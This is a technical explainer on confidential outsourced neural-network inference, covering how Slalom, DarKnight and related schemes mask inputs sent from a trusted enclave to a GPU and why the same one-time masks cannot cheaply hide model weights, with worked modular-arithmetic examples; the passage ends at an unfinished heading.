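# Why hiding model weights is harder than hiding inputs in outsourced inference

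## What is sent to the accelerator, and what must it not learn?

In outsourced inference, a small processor that can keep data secret sends the heavy arithmetic of a neural network to a faster chip that cannot. The user's input, such as a photograph or a medical question, may need to be hidden from the faster chip. So may the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training and represent most of what the developer paid for. Researchers have known since 2018 how to hide the input with little extra computation. For mostly algebraic reasons, the same method does not work for the weights, and in 2026 several teams broke schemes that tried to hide them by other means.

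### The enclave and the accelerator

An *enclave*, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a protected part of a processor. The hardware prevents the rest of the machine, including the operating system and whoever administers it, from accessing the enclave's memory. An enclave can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of the code it is running, which a remote party can check before sending it a secret. Two widely studied designs are Intel's SGX and Arm's TrustZone, which is common in phones.

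Running the whole network inside the enclave is slow. In *Slalom* (2018), the paper that began this line of work, Tramèr and Boneh ran MobileNet, a small image-recognition network, at 16 images a second in an SGX enclave and 900 on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). Protecting the input with cryptography alone was much slower still. Gazelle, which does this without an enclave, needed 3.5 seconds for one image on a model that the enclave ran at 450 images a second. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) still puts the overhead of such cryptography at two to four orders of magnitude.

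The enclave runs on a CPU, which is slow at multiplying large matrices, and it can also run short of memory. The SGX processors of 2018 reserved 128 MB for enclaves, while VGG16, a larger image network, has about 550 MB of weights. The processor has to swap the excess in and out of enclave memory, which is very slow. This shortage no longer affects every enclave. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) lists 16 to 64 MB for TrustZone but gigabytes for newer server designs, which protect an entire virtual machine. *OTRO* (2026) puts the capacity of those newer designs in the terabytes.

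Speed is a problem even when the enclave has enough memory. Saini and colleagues found that an enclave's CPU took over 70 milliseconds to multiply a vector by one large matrix from a single layer of Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. Repeating that multiplication in each of the model's 32 layers takes more than two seconds per token, the word fragment the model produces at each step. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TZ-LLM*, found that the CPU on a phone-class board took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt, and that the board's AI chip was 12.5 times faster.

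Designers therefore split the network between the enclave and the accelerator. A *linear layer* multiplies a vector x, the *activation* from the previous layer, by a fixed weight matrix W to give xW. Between linear layers are non-linear steps, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The matrix that Saini and colleagues timed has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns, so multiplying by it takes about 59 million scalar multiplications, while the input and output vectors have 18,432 entries in total. An enclave that processes each entry only a few times does a tiny fraction of the work. Tramèr and Boneh found that the non-linear steps in VGG16 account for about 1.5% of the computation on a single CPU thread.

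The products therefore go to the *accelerator*, a GPU or similar chip outside the enclave, whose memory and traffic the adversary can read. The non-linear steps stay inside because they take little compute and are hard to outsource safely. If the enclave adds a random vector to x, the result of the matrix multiplication shifts by an amount that the enclave can calculate separately, but this is not true of setting negative values to zero. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same division in current schemes for language models, except that the token-to-token products inside the attention mechanism also go to the accelerator, because they contain no weights of their own and the work of computing them grows with the square of the text's length.

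### A curious host and a curious owner

Suppose a hospital sends scans to a company that runs a diagnostic model on its own servers. The company must not see the scans, but there is no point in hiding the weights from its GPU, whether the company owns the model or the model is public. Slalom fits this case, and Tramèr and Boneh say it beats running everything in the enclave when the server has access to the model.

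A developer may also have to run a proprietary model on a customer's hardware, because a bank may refuse to let documents leave the building and a car cannot wait for a network connection. The device owner already has the data but must not get the weights, so the enclave on the device protects the developer's weights from the owner.

Unprotected weights are easy to steal. *Tessera* (2026) reports recovering 100% of the weights of three networks on an NVIDIA Jetson board, where the CPU and the accelerator share one memory, by reading that memory through a standard system file, without an exploit. Even with an enclave, the device owner can record everything sent to the accelerator, so *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) treats the GPU and its memory as open to inspection.

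Papers differ on what else this adversary can do. Saini and colleagues let the device owner alter the traffic as well as watch it. Zhou and colleagues assume an adversary that follows the protocol and only records the traffic, but knows the public model from which the developer fine-tuned the secret one and has a little labelled data. In both cases the device owner can query the model, whereas a cloud host spying on someone else's scan normally cannot. The host and the device owner can also be the same adversary. For example, a company that runs its own model on rented servers may want to hide both the weights and its customers' data from the servers' owner.

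If an accelerator has its own protected memory and the model's owner trusts it, the problem goes away. Such accelerators are available for servers. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations and covers deployment on customers' premises. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a throughput loss of 1–3% with good configuration and 30–40% with stock software, while *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found 21–30% more latency on the older chip. Whether owners should trust this hardware is less settled. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the weights sit unencrypted in GPU memory behind access controls, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) observes that recent designs gave up resistance to physical attack for speed, which is a poor tradeoff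 when the attacker has physical possession of the machine. Smaller machines mostly lack such accelerators. The GPUs in NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* for confidential containers are all server parts, and a reply in the developer-forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* rules out support on that desktop machine. Phones normally leave the AI chip outside the secure world, but the prototype of Wang and colleagues switches it in and out for each job.

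### Privacy and model privacy

Tramèr and Boneh's Slalom paper defines *privacy* and *model privacy* separately. Privacy means that the server "learns no information about the user's input x". The definition of model privacy depends on who supplies the model. If the user supplies it, the server must learn nothing about it beyond details such as its approximate size. If the server supplies it, the user must learn nothing about it beyond what the answers reveal. When a model runs on a customer's device, the developer takes the role of Slalom's user because the developer supplies the model, and the device owner takes the role of the server.

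The formal definitions show that input privacy and model privacy are largely separate goals. The adversary's *view* is everything it sees, namely the stored data, the incoming vectors and the accelerator's results. Input privacy requires that, for any model F and any two inputs x and x′, the adversary cannot distinguish the view of a run on x from the view of a run on x′. Model privacy against the server requires the same for two models F and F′ run on the same input x. The definition of input privacy gives the server F at the outset, so a scheme can satisfy it even if it reveals every weight.

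Slalom does exactly that, and Tramèr and Boneh state that it does not provide model privacy against the server. (A corollary in the same paper does promise "model privacy", but for a model that belongs to the server, and so only against the remote client.)

Activations still need protection when the weights are the secret, because anyone who knows a linear layer's inputs and outputs has a set of equations for its weights W.

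### Whole numbers that wrap around

Ordinary decimals are hard to hide by adding random numbers to them. Suppose the enclave adds a random number between −100 and 100 to an activation, and the accelerator receives 102.9. The adversary then knows that the activation was at least 2.9. A wider range makes such leaks rarer but doesn't rule them out, and no one can draw a number uniformly from all the real numbers. A wider range also makes the result less accurate. When a computer adds a huge number to a small one, it rounds away the small number's last digits, and subtracting the huge number afterwards does not restore them.

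Arithmetic *modulo a prime* p avoids both difficulties. It uses only the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and replaces each result with its remainder after division by p. With p = 7, 5 + 4 = 2 and 3 × 5 = 1. Because p is prime, division by anything except zero also works, so these numbers form a *finite field*, and the usual rules of matrix algebra hold. Sums that pass p − 1 wrap around to start again from 0, so adding a mask never takes a value out of range, and every subtraction is exact.

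Slalom must first convert the network's weights and inputs to whole numbers. It multiplies each by 2⁸ = 256 and rounds, so 0.37 becomes 95. The product of two such numbers is scaled by 256², so Slalom divides by 256 and rounds again after each linear layer. Tramèr and Boneh chose the modulus p = 2²⁴ − 3, or 16,777,213, which is large enough that the true values in their networks never wrap around. Masked values often do, but removing the mask undoes the wrapping.

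Rounding reduced accuracy on the standard ImageNet test only slightly, from 71.0% to 70.6% for VGG16 and from 76.9% to 76.4% for the 50-layer ResNet. The conversion does require more computing resources. Slalom's GPU had to work in double precision to get exact remainders, and the matrix that Saini and colleagues timed doubles from 112 to 224 MB when its 16-bit entries become 32-bit integers.

### A pad, used once

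The *one-time pad* hides a number m in this arithmetic by adding a secret number r, drawn uniformly from 0 to p − 1, and releasing c = m + r modulo p. If p = 7 and the adversary sees c = 2, m could be 0 with r = 2, or 5 with r = 4. Every possible m matches exactly one r, and all values of r were equally likely, so the adversary learns nothing about m from c. A vector needs a separate random number for each entry, so the pad is as long as the message. Claude Shannon showed that perfect hiding generally requires a key at least that long. Slalom adds such a pad to the vector entering each linear layer.

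The argument fails the second time the pad is used. From c₁ = m₁ + r and c₂ = m₂ + r, the adversary computes

c₁ − c₂ = m₁ − m₂

and r has dropped out. Wherever two activations agree, the difference is zero, so the adversary sees at once which entries changed. If the adversary knows m₁, things are worse, since c₁ − m₁ is the pad itself and unlocks everything else hidden under it. Device owners choose their own queries and so may well know m₁. Slalom accordingly uses each pad for one linear layer in one query and then discards it.

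### Perfect and computational secrecy

The pad gives *perfect secrecy*, also called information-theoretic secrecy: the view carries no information about the secret, whatever computing power the adversary has. For every possible view v and any two secrets s and s′,

Pr[view = v | secret = s] = Pr[view = v | secret = s′].

*Computational secrecy* asks for less. The view may contain the secret in principle, provided that extracting anything usable would mean solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. For every efficient program A that looks at the view and outputs 0 or 1,

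|Pr[A(view) = 1 | secret = s] − Pr[A(view) = 1 | secret = s′]| ≤ negl(λ).

Here λ measures the size of the keys, and negl(λ) stands for a quantity that eventually falls below 1/λᶜ for every fixed power c.

Slalom's protection of inputs is computational, and its only assumption is that nobody can tell a pseudorandom generator's output from random numbers. The enclave uses the generator to stretch a short random seed into long pads, so it doesn't have to store them. In their proof, Tramèr and Boneh replace the generator's output with truly random numbers and show that the accelerator's view then has the same distribution for any two inputs.

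For weights, both formulas need an adjustment when the adversary is the device owner, because an owner who sees the model's final answers can tell apart two models that answer differently, however well the enclave hides everything else. The sensible requirement is that the adversary's view reveal nothing more about the weights than *black-box access* does, which is the ability to send queries and see only the final answers.

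Work on hiding weights often uses a looser standard. Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful if it yields a substitute model whose accuracy is within a set margin of the original's. Their definition covers every efficient attack, but they tested their new scheme only against the attack they had built for older ones, without adapting it. They do not claim that the scheme is secure in general.

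## How do Slalom and DarKnight hide inputs, and why do the weights stay readable?

Adding a pad to x only helps if the enclave can later remove the pad's effect from the accelerator's answer. For a linear layer it can, because

(x + r)W = xW + rW.

The accelerator computes the left-hand side, and an enclave that already has rW subtracts it to get xW. The random vector r is the *input mask*, and rW is the *unmasking term*. Computing rW takes as much work as computing xW, so the enclave saves time during a query only if it computes rW in advance. It can do this because r does not depend on the user's input. Tramèr and Boneh therefore split Slalom into *offline* work, which the enclave does before a query arrives, and *online* work, which it does while the user waits.

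### One layer in numbers

Take arithmetic modulo 11, a weight matrix W with rows (2, 5) and (7, 1), and an activation x = (3, 4).

1. Offline, the enclave draws r = (6, 9). It computes rW = (6×2 + 9×7, 6×5 + 9×1) = (75, 39), which is (9, 6) modulo 11, and stores the result.
2. Online, it computes x + r = (9, 13) = (9, 2) and sends this to the accelerator.
3. The accelerator computes (9, 2)W = (32, 47) = (10, 3) and sends that back.
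4. The enclave subtracts the unmasking term: (10, 3) − (9, 6) = (1, −3) = (1, 8).

Multiplying x by W directly gives (34, 19), which is also (1, 8) modulo 11. A real network needs a modulus large enough that values like 34 and 19 do not wrap around. The enclave then applies the non-linear step to the result to get the next layer's input, and repeats the procedure with a new r and the next weight matrix. Its online work on each linear layer is one addition per input entry and one subtraction per output entry, plus fetching the unmasking term and any checking of the result.

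The adversary now has (9, 2), (10, 3) and W. The first vector is x under a one-time pad, so it reveals nothing about x. The second reveals nothing more, since anyone who has (9, 2) and W can compute it. But W is stored in the accelerator's memory as the plain numbers 2, 5, 7 and 1, because the accelerator needs W to do the multiplication in step 3.

Someone who could read only the traffic, and not the accelerator's memory, would soon have W too. Suppose that in a second query the accelerator receives (4, 1) and returns (4, 10). If the first column of W is (a, b), the two queries give

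9a + 2b = 10 and 4a + b = 4,

so a = 2 and b = 7. The second column follows in the same way. The input masks even help with this, because random vectors are almost always linearly independent, so a layer with m input entries gives up its weights after about m masked vectors.

### What the proofs cover

Under Theorem 3.2 of the Slalom paper, inputs are computationally secret from the accelerator, and a false result passes the enclave's check (Freivalds' algorithm, a quick randomised test) with only a tiny probability. The inputs stay secret even if the accelerator returns wrong answers, because each new vector it receives has a fresh mask regardless of what happened before.

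The theorem does not cover the weights, which the accelerator has from the start. Corollary 3.3 extends the result to a remote user of a server with a secure enclave, and adds model privacy when the model belongs to the server. In the proof, the user sends x to the enclave over an encrypted channel and receives only the answer and a commitment that ties the server to one model. The user therefore learns no more about the weights than the answer reveals.

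That does not help a developer whose model runs on a customer's machine. Tramèr and Boneh repeat in a passage on training that Slalom "does not try to hide the model weights" from the untrusted processor, and add that private training might require hiding them.

### Speed, and the work that the figures leave out

Tramèr and Boneh ran Slalom on a desktop processor with SGX, using one enclave thread and an NVIDIA TITAN XP graphics card. When it both hid inputs and checked results, Slalom processed 4 to 11 times as many images per second as the enclave alone. VGG16 ran 10.7 times as fast and a variant of MobileNet 4.1 times, rising to 13.0 and 5.0 without the check. MobileNet gains less because its designers minimized the multiplications in each layer, while the time spent masking depends on how many values enter and leave the layer. ResNets of 18 to 152 layers ran 4.4 to 9.0 times as fast,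 but those runs tested only speed, because the preliminary implementation performed all the operations without proper unmasking terms.

The GPU accounted for at most 10% of Slalom's running time. Most of the rest went to masking, unmasking and checking inside the enclave, so a faster GPU would hardly have helped.

Masks account for a large part of that overhead. With checking alone, VGG16 ran 20.3 times as fast as in the enclave, and adding the masks roughly halved this. The enclave can regenerate r from a short seed, but it has to store rW, which is as long as the layer's output. VGG16's linear layers output 13.6 million numbers per image. At four bytes each, the unmasking terms take up about 54 MB for one image and about 54 GB for a thousand. The enclave has only 128 MB of protected memory, so Slalom encrypts the terms and keeps them in ordinary memory or on disk. During a query, the enclave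 has to load and decrypt them layer by layer, which requires either a lot of RAM or a fast drive.

None of these speedups include the offline work. In *Slalom at the Carnival* (2024), Bruhns, Berndt and colleagues pointed out that preparing masks for one query means running all the network's linear layers on random vectors inside the enclave. The offline and online work together therefore take longer than running the query in the enclave, and the GPU is idle during the offline part. If queries come too fast, the enclave runs out of masks. Bruhns and colleagues also found that Slalom's published code computes the unmasking terms outside the enclave, with a comment that calls this "obviously insecure". This prototype shortcut does not affect the proofs, but it means nobody had measured the offline phase inside the enclave, where it is supposed to run.

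So the 4-to-11-fold gain applies to bursts. Tramèr and Boneh similarly say that the two-stage design suits data that arrives at irregular intervals and then needs fast processing. On a server that is busy all day, Slalom's masks take more enclave time than they save.

### DarKnight sends the noise through the accelerators

Slalom's offline work also assumes that W stays fixed. During training, W changes after every batch of examples, which makes the stored rW useless. *DarKnight* (Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram, 2021) does not store rW. Its accelerators multiply the noise by W along with the data, and the enclave separates the results afterwards.

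The enclave collects K inputs x₁, …, x_K and draws one random vector r of the same length. It also picks a secret invertible matrix A with K + 1 rows and columns, and uses the entries of A to form K + 1 mixtures:

x̄ᵢ = aᵢ,₁x₁ + … + aᵢ,_K x_K + aᵢ,_K₊₁ r, for i = 1, …, K + 1.

Each mixture goes to a different accelerator, which returns x̄ᵢW. If X is the matrix whose rows are x₁, …, x_K and r, then the mixtures are the rows of AX and the accelerators' answers are the rows of AXW. The enclave undoes the mixing:

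A⁻¹(AXW) = XW.

The first K rows of XW are the wanted results x₁W, …, x_KW. The last row is rW, which the enclave throws away.

The earlier numbers show this at work for K = 1. Let A have rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). One accelerator receives x + r = (9, 2) and returns (10, 3), as before. Another receives x + 2r = (15, 22) = (4, 0) and returns (8, 9). The inverse of A has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1), so the enclave computes

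2 × (10, 3) − (8, 9) = (12, −3) = (1, 8),

which is xW. The second row of the inverse gives (8, 9) − (10, 3) = (−2, 6) = (9, 6). That is the unmasking term which Slalom's enclave had to prepare in advance.

The accelerator does one extra multiplication by W for every K inputs, or 25% more work with K = 4. The enclave stores only A, which has 25 entries when K = 4.

#### Accelerators that compare notes

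DarKnight's privacy theorem covers what a single accelerator receives. DarKnight works modulo the prime 2²⁵ − 39, and r is uniformly random, so a mixture containing any non-zero multiple of r is uniformly random too. The mixture has zero mutual information with the inputs, meaning it reveals nothing about them. This is perfect secrecy if r is truly random rather than pseudorandom.

Two accelerators that pool their mixtures can learn much more. In the example, they would hold x + r and x + 2r. If they knew A, they could recover x. Without A, they would still know that x is a linear combination of the two vectors, so even for an image of 150,000 numbers, only two coefficients would be unknown.

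To withstand M colluding accelerators, the enclave mixes in M separate noise vectors and spreads the mixtures over K + M accelerators. One more allows it to check the results by computing them in two ways. With K′ accelerators in total, the condition is

K + M + 1 ≤ K′,

so four inputs and two colluders require seven accelerators. The proof needs the noise in any M mixtures to be impossible to cancel. Hashemi and colleagues infer this from the matrix of noise coefficients having full rank, which isn't quite enough: such a matrix can still contain a column of zeros, and one accelerator would then receive a mixture with no noise in it. Random coefficients modulo a 25-bit prime very rarely go wrong in this way, and the enclave could test for it and draw again.

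A more serious limit is that DarKnight gives no provable privacy if all the accelerators collude. Hashemi and colleagues have in mind a cloud in which hackers have compromised only some machines, and they suggest renting GPUs in different regions or from different companies. They tested DarKnight on a single server with several GPUs and an emulated network link. The administrator of such a server can read every mixture, and so can the owner of a device that contains all the accelerators.

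An earlier preprint of *DarKnight* (Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram, 2020) sent all the mixtures to one GPU. It used ordinary decimals with Gaussian noise and reported leakage of less than one bit from a megapixel image. The theorem behind that figure bounds the mutual information between an input and all K + 1 mixtures by a quantity that shrinks as the noise grows. The bound cannot hold as stated, because it treats the mixing coefficients as fixed numbers, and anyone who has those numbers and all K + 1 mixtures can invert the mixing exactly, as the enclave does, however strong the noise. Any protection would have to come from keeping A secret, which the bound does not take into account. The 2021 version avoids the problem by giving each accelerator one mixture.

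#### Performance, and where the weights are

With K = 4, DarKnight ran VGG16 15 times as fast as the enclave alone and 30% faster than Slalom. With K = 3 and checking of results, it was about 13 times as fast as the enclave and 1.45 times as fast as Slalom. Hashemi and colleagues attribute the difference to memory, since Slalom's enclave has to fetch and decrypt unmasking terms at every layer. Mixing more than four images at once made DarKnight slower because the data no longer fitted in the enclave. On average, DarKnight sped up inference 12.5 times and training 6.5 times, but three GPUs with no privacy protection still trained the same networks 24 to 41 times faster than DarKnight.

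The choice between the two systems therefore depends on which resources are scarce. Slalom needs only one accelerator but plenty of idle time beforehand, while DarKnight needs no idle time but requires several inputs at once and several accelerators whose operators do not collude.

Neither Slalom nor DarKnight hides the weights. DarKnight loads W into the cloud server in a form the GPUs can read, and Hashemi and colleagues treat hiding the model from the server as out of scope. Training exposes the weights again after each batch, when the enclave computes the change to W and sends it to the GPUs, which update their copies. These updates can also leak information about the training data. The privacy theorem does not cover this leak, and Hashemi and colleagues rely on large batches to obscure the information.

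### Making masks from public vectors

Bruhns and colleagues keep Slalom's online phase and try to make the offline phase cheap. Their method, Carnival, has the accelerator generate n random vectors s₁, …, sₙ and compute s₁W, …, sₙW. All of these are public. For each query, the enclave secretly picks some of the vectors, by drawing a random bit kⱼ for each, and adds them up:

r = k₁s₁ + … + kₙsₙ and rW = k₁(s₁W) + … + kₙ(sₙW).

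In the running example, the public vectors might include (2, 5) and (4, 4), with products (6, 4) and (3, 2). An enclave that picks these two adds the vectors to get r = (6, 9) and adds their products to get rW = (9, 6), without multiplying anything. The adversary knows every vector on the list, but not which ones the enclave added.

The security argument assumes that *subset sum* is hard, meaning that nobody who is given a list of n numbers and the total of some of them can efficiently find a selection with that total. If so, a known theorem implies that the totals look random. The best published attack takes about 2^(0.283n) steps, so Bruhns and colleagues set n = 453 to make it take about 2¹²⁸. They timed single matrix multiplications, which an H100 GPU did 1,000 to 5,000 times faster than an SGX enclave, and divided that speedup by 453 to estimate that the offline phase would run 2.2 to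 11 times faster.

This argument has a gap because the theorem is about sums of single large numbers, each with more bits than there are items on the list. In Carnival, each item is a long vector of small numbers, and one selection applies to all its entries, which makes the problem ordinary linear algebra. Suppose the inputs have three entries and the public vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). In any mask built from these, the third entry is the sum of the first two. If x = (3, 4, 5) and r = (1, 1, 2), the accelerator receives (4, 5, 7). The adversary computes 7 − 4 − 5 = −2, which cancels the mask and gives the exact value of 5 − 3 − 4, the third entry of x minus the first two.

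In general, if the input has m entries, n public vectors leave at least m − n such combinations exposed. VGG16's last layer takes 4,096 inputs, so with n = 453 the adversary learns 3,643 independent combinations of them from one query, without solving any subset-sum problem. Preventing this leak would take at least 4,096 public vectors, and by the same estimate the speedup would fall to between 0.24 and 1.2. The systems that Saini and colleagues broke in 2026 similarly built all their masks from a small fixed set.

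Carnival would leave the weights readable even if its masks were sound, since the accelerator has to multiply W by the public vectors. Bruhns and colleagues assume that the accelerator knows the network. They set model privacy aside, arguing that strong attacks already extract models through queries.

### Input masks for language models

Slalom's method is still in use. In *SpliTEE*, Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) applied it to two language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, using Intel's TDX, one of the newer virtual-machine enclaves. On their machine, the GPU generated text 10 to 27 times faster than the enclave. They also showed that the masks are necessary, since an attacker's model reconstructed prompts from unmasked activations with almost 80% accuracy.

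Slalom's masks require rounding, which can reduce accuracy more in a language model than it did in Slalom's image networks. Batan Arachchige and colleagues cite a loss of up to 1.9% in an earlier language-model system that used Slalom's masks. They instead add Gaussian noise to ordinary decimals and then, as Slalom does, subtract the noise's precomputed effect. Their system ran almost twice as fast as the enclave alone and up to 43% faster than Slalom adapted to the same models.

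The guarantee is weaker, however. It is *differential privacy*, which limits how much the adversary's view can change when one token of the prompt changes. A parameter ε sets the limit, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. The guarantee weakens with repeated use, so N vectors masked at level ε have a combined level of √N × ε. A prompt passes through many outsourced layers, and the process repeats for each token of the answer, but the level that Batan Arachchige and colleagues state covers only one outsourced operation. They explain that covering them all would require an overwhelming amount of noise, and too much noise brings back the rounding errors of decimal arithmetic. For the rest they rely on a test, in which an attacker's model trained on noisy activations recovered no more of a prompt than an unrelated prompt would have had in common with it.

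Slalom and DarKnight aim to keep the prompt from the provider and the weights from the user. They use noise to hide the prompt. Hiding the weights from the user takes no cryptography, because the model runs on the provider's server and the user sees only the output text. The enclave and the GPU both hold the weights W in plain form. If the same machine were in the user's office, the noise would only be hiding the prompt from the user who wrote it, and the user could copy the weights from the GPU.

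## Why can the same one-time mask not be put on the weights?

A one-time pad hides a matrix just as well as it hides a vector. The enclave draws a random matrix R of the same shape as W, with each entry uniform between 0 and p − 1, and gives the accelerator W + R instead of W. This gives the weights perfect secrecy. The enclave can reuse R for every query because R only ever masks one message, W.

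The difficulty comes when the enclave has to remove the mask from the accelerator's answer:

x(W + R) = xW + xR.

With a mask R on the weights, the unmasking term is xR. With an input mask it was rW, which the enclave could compute before the user sent anything because it already had r and W. The enclave cannot compute xR in advance because x arrives with the query in the first layer, and in every later layer x is available only after the enclave finishes the previous layer. It therefore has to compute xR while the user waits, which takes as much work as computing xW because R has as many entries as W.

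Inputs are easier to mask than weights because W stays the same between queries while x changes, not because of matrix multiplication itself. In training, the weights change too, so the input masks of Tramèr and Boneh lose this advantage.

### The example with masked weights

Take the earlier layer modulo 11, where W has rows (2, 5) and (7, 1), and x = (3, 4).

1. Offline, the enclave draws R with rows (4, 8) and (3, 10). It gives the accelerator W + R, which has rows (6, 2) and (10, 0).
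2. Online, it sends x = (3, 4).
3. The accelerator returns x(W + R) = (58, 6) = (3, 6).
4. The enclave computes xR = (3×4 + 4×3, 3×8 + 4×10) = (24, 64) = (2, 9).
5. It subtracts: (3, 6) − (2, 9) = (1, −3) = (1, 8).

The answer is right, and the accelerator gets no information about which two-by-two matrix W is. But step 4 takes four multiplications, as many as multiplying x by W directly, so using the accelerator saves the enclave no work.

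On the 14,336-by-4,096 matrix that Saini and colleagues timed, the two kinds of mask compare as follows.

| | Input mask r | Weight mask R |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers needed | 14,336 for each query | 58.7 million, once |
| Unmasking term | rW | xR |
| Can the enclave prepare it offline? | Yes | No |
| Enclave's online arithmetic | 18,432 additions and subtractions | 58.7 million multiplications, and about as many additions |

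Masking the weights takes about 3,200 times as many multiplications as masking the input takes additions and subtractions. Those multiplications are the same ones that took the enclave's CPU over 70 milliseconds.

Zhou and colleagues considered the same construction in 2026, with Gaussian noise for R, and called it "self-defeating". They grant that it gives exact results and strong security, but the enclave must compute XR, which makes the outsourcing redundant. They therefore require that applying and removing a mask together take the enclave far less computation than XW would. No dense random R meets that requirement if the enclave multiplies by it in the ordinary way.

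### Five ways round the multiplication

The enclave could keep one R permanently, as in the example, but each query would then need a full multiplication by R. R also takes up 224 MB for this one matrix, as much as W in the same format, so an enclave with room for R could store W instead and compute xW without help. A smaller enclave could store a short seed and regenerate R from it, but it would then have to produce 58.7 million pseudorandom numbers per query in addition to doing the multiplications. Either way, the network runs no faster than it would inside the enclave, and *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that running a whole model there is up to 50 times slower.

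Input masks add little overhead because the enclave prepares a fresh one for every query. Preparing a fresh R for every query would not help with xR, which the enclave still cannot compute until x arrives. The enclave would also have to write a whole new matrix and send it to the accelerator. That is 224 MB of data, compared with about 74 KB of traffic in both directions for an input mask. Across Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, this matrix alone would require sending about 7 GB per token.

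The enclave could instead choose R after receiving x, so that xR is known in advance. In the example, it could draw (4, 8) as the first row of R and then pick (8, 5) as the second, which makes xR = (0, 0). The accelerator would receive the rows (6, 2) and (4, 6) and return (1, 8), and the enclave would have nothing to subtract. But (1, 8) is xW, which gives the accelerator two equations for the weights. The enclave can avoid this by aiming for a secret random value of xR instead of zero. But to find the last row of R, it has to multiply every other row by its entry of x and add up the results, which is nearly the whole multiplication that the accelerator was supposed to do.

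Current systems change their masks every few rounds, as Zhou and colleagues describe. These masks are structured and take much less computation to remove than R. A device owner who records several versions of the masked weights can compare them.

#### Batches

Suppose b queries arrive together, and let X be the matrix whose rows are their activations. One fresh R can be used for all of them, so the work of writing and sending W + R falls by a factor of b per query. The work of unmasking each query stays the same, because the enclave must compute XR, which has b rows, and each row takes 58.7 million multiplications. A batch of 100 takes 5.9 billion.

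That count assumes the schoolbook method. Faster methods can multiply two large matrices in fewer steps than computing the vector products separately. According to the blog post *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026), OpenAI showed in October 2026 that about n^2.25 steps are enough to multiply two n-by-n matrices, compared with n³ for the schoolbook method. In November it proved that any circuit that does this using additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. (The lower bound is for circuits that take both matrices as inputs, so it does not rule out a faster method for an enclave that prepares R in advance.) Methods of this kind save time only for matrices far larger than any in a neural network. Even if they were practical, the enclave could use them to compute XW as easily as XR.

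#### Masking both sides

In the example the accelerator also saw x, which a real scheme has to hide. So suppose the enclave masks the input as well, by sending d = x − r. Then

xW = dW + rW,

and the enclave has rW ready. This looks promising, because d is a random vector that reveals nothing, and the live input no longer appears next to W.

The accelerator, however, holds W + R, so it returns dW + dR. The enclave has to subtract dR, which it can't compute in advance because d depends on x. With r = (6, 9), the enclave sends d = (3 − 6, 4 − 9) = (8, 6) and gets back (9, 5). It then computes dR = (50, 124) = (6, 3), which again takes four multiplications. Subtracting gives dW = (3, 2), and adding the stored rW = (9, 6) gives (12, 8) = (1, 8). The input is now safe, but the enclave has saved no multiplications. Since dR = xR − rR, the enclave can prepare rR in advance but still has to compute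 xR once x arrives.

#### Sending the mask out too

The accelerator is good at multiplying, so the enclave might ask it to compute xR as well. It cannot hand over R in the clear, but it could add a second mask L of a kind that is cheap to remove. For example, L could be a column of numbers times a row of numbers, so that xL takes only one multiplication per entry of x and one per entry of the output. The accelerator would hold W + R and R + L and compute

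x(W + R) − x(R + L) = x(W − L),

after which the enclave adds xL.

The arithmetic works. Let L have two identical rows (3, 1), so that R + L has rows (7, 9) and (6, 0). The accelerator's two products are (3, 6) and (1, 5), and their difference is (2, 1). The enclave adds xL = (10, 7) and gets (1, 8). But the accelerator can subtract the matrices themselves:

(W + R) − (R + L) = W − L.

This has rows (10, 4) and (4, 0), and R has dropped out, as a pad does when it covers two messages. All that now protects the weights is L, the cheap mask, and the enclave might as well have used L alone. Further masks of the same sort would not help, because the accelerator can always combine the matrices in the way the scheme asks it to combine the products. (Giving R to a second accelerator, which never shares data with the one holding W + R, would avoid this particular problem.)

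Systems that try to hide both inputs and weights also use one-time masks only for the inputs. In *Amulet* (2025), the enclave generates new one-time pads ahead of time for the inputs of every inference. It transforms the weights only once, before any queries, by multiplying each W on the left and right by secret invertible matrices, and the transformed weights are then reused. The design that Saini and colleagues analysed likewise uses one-time pads for activations but only secretly reorders the weights.

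### Could preparing R in advance make xR cheap?

Every estimate so far assumes that computing xR takes one multiplication for each entry of R. But the enclave has R long before any query arrives and could spend days preparing it, for instance by building tables. If this preparation let the enclave compute xR quickly, the weight mask would work after all.

Such a method would make the accelerator unnecessary. To see this, take any weight matrix W, draw a uniformly random matrix M, and write

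xW = x(W + M) − xM.

W + M and M are each uniformly random on their own. If an enclave had a fast method for multiplying by random matrices, it could prepare both matrices, keep them private, and compute xW with two fast products and a subtraction, without an accelerator. A uniformly random weight mask therefore saves the enclave at most about half of its online work compared with this approach. In practice, the saving is likely to be smaller or negative, because trained weights may have many zeros or use few bits, which makes xW faster to compute, whereas M is always dense and full-width.

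*Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* (Couteau, Melissaris and Sajith, 2026) proves a stronger version, which applies even if the method gives the right product for only a small fraction α of random matrices and vectors. The construction starts from one random matrix and repeatedly changes it by adding the product of a random column and a random row. This soon produces matrices on which the method works. The construction prepares each matrix separately and, when a vector arrives, tries them in turn. It can convert an answer for any of them into an answer for the starting matrix with a few operations per entry of the vector, and a quick random test identifies a correct answer. Preparation and query times grow only in proportion to 1/α, and the result holds for every matrix over every finite field. Random matrices are therefore about as hard to multiply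 by as the worst ones.

#### The conjecture

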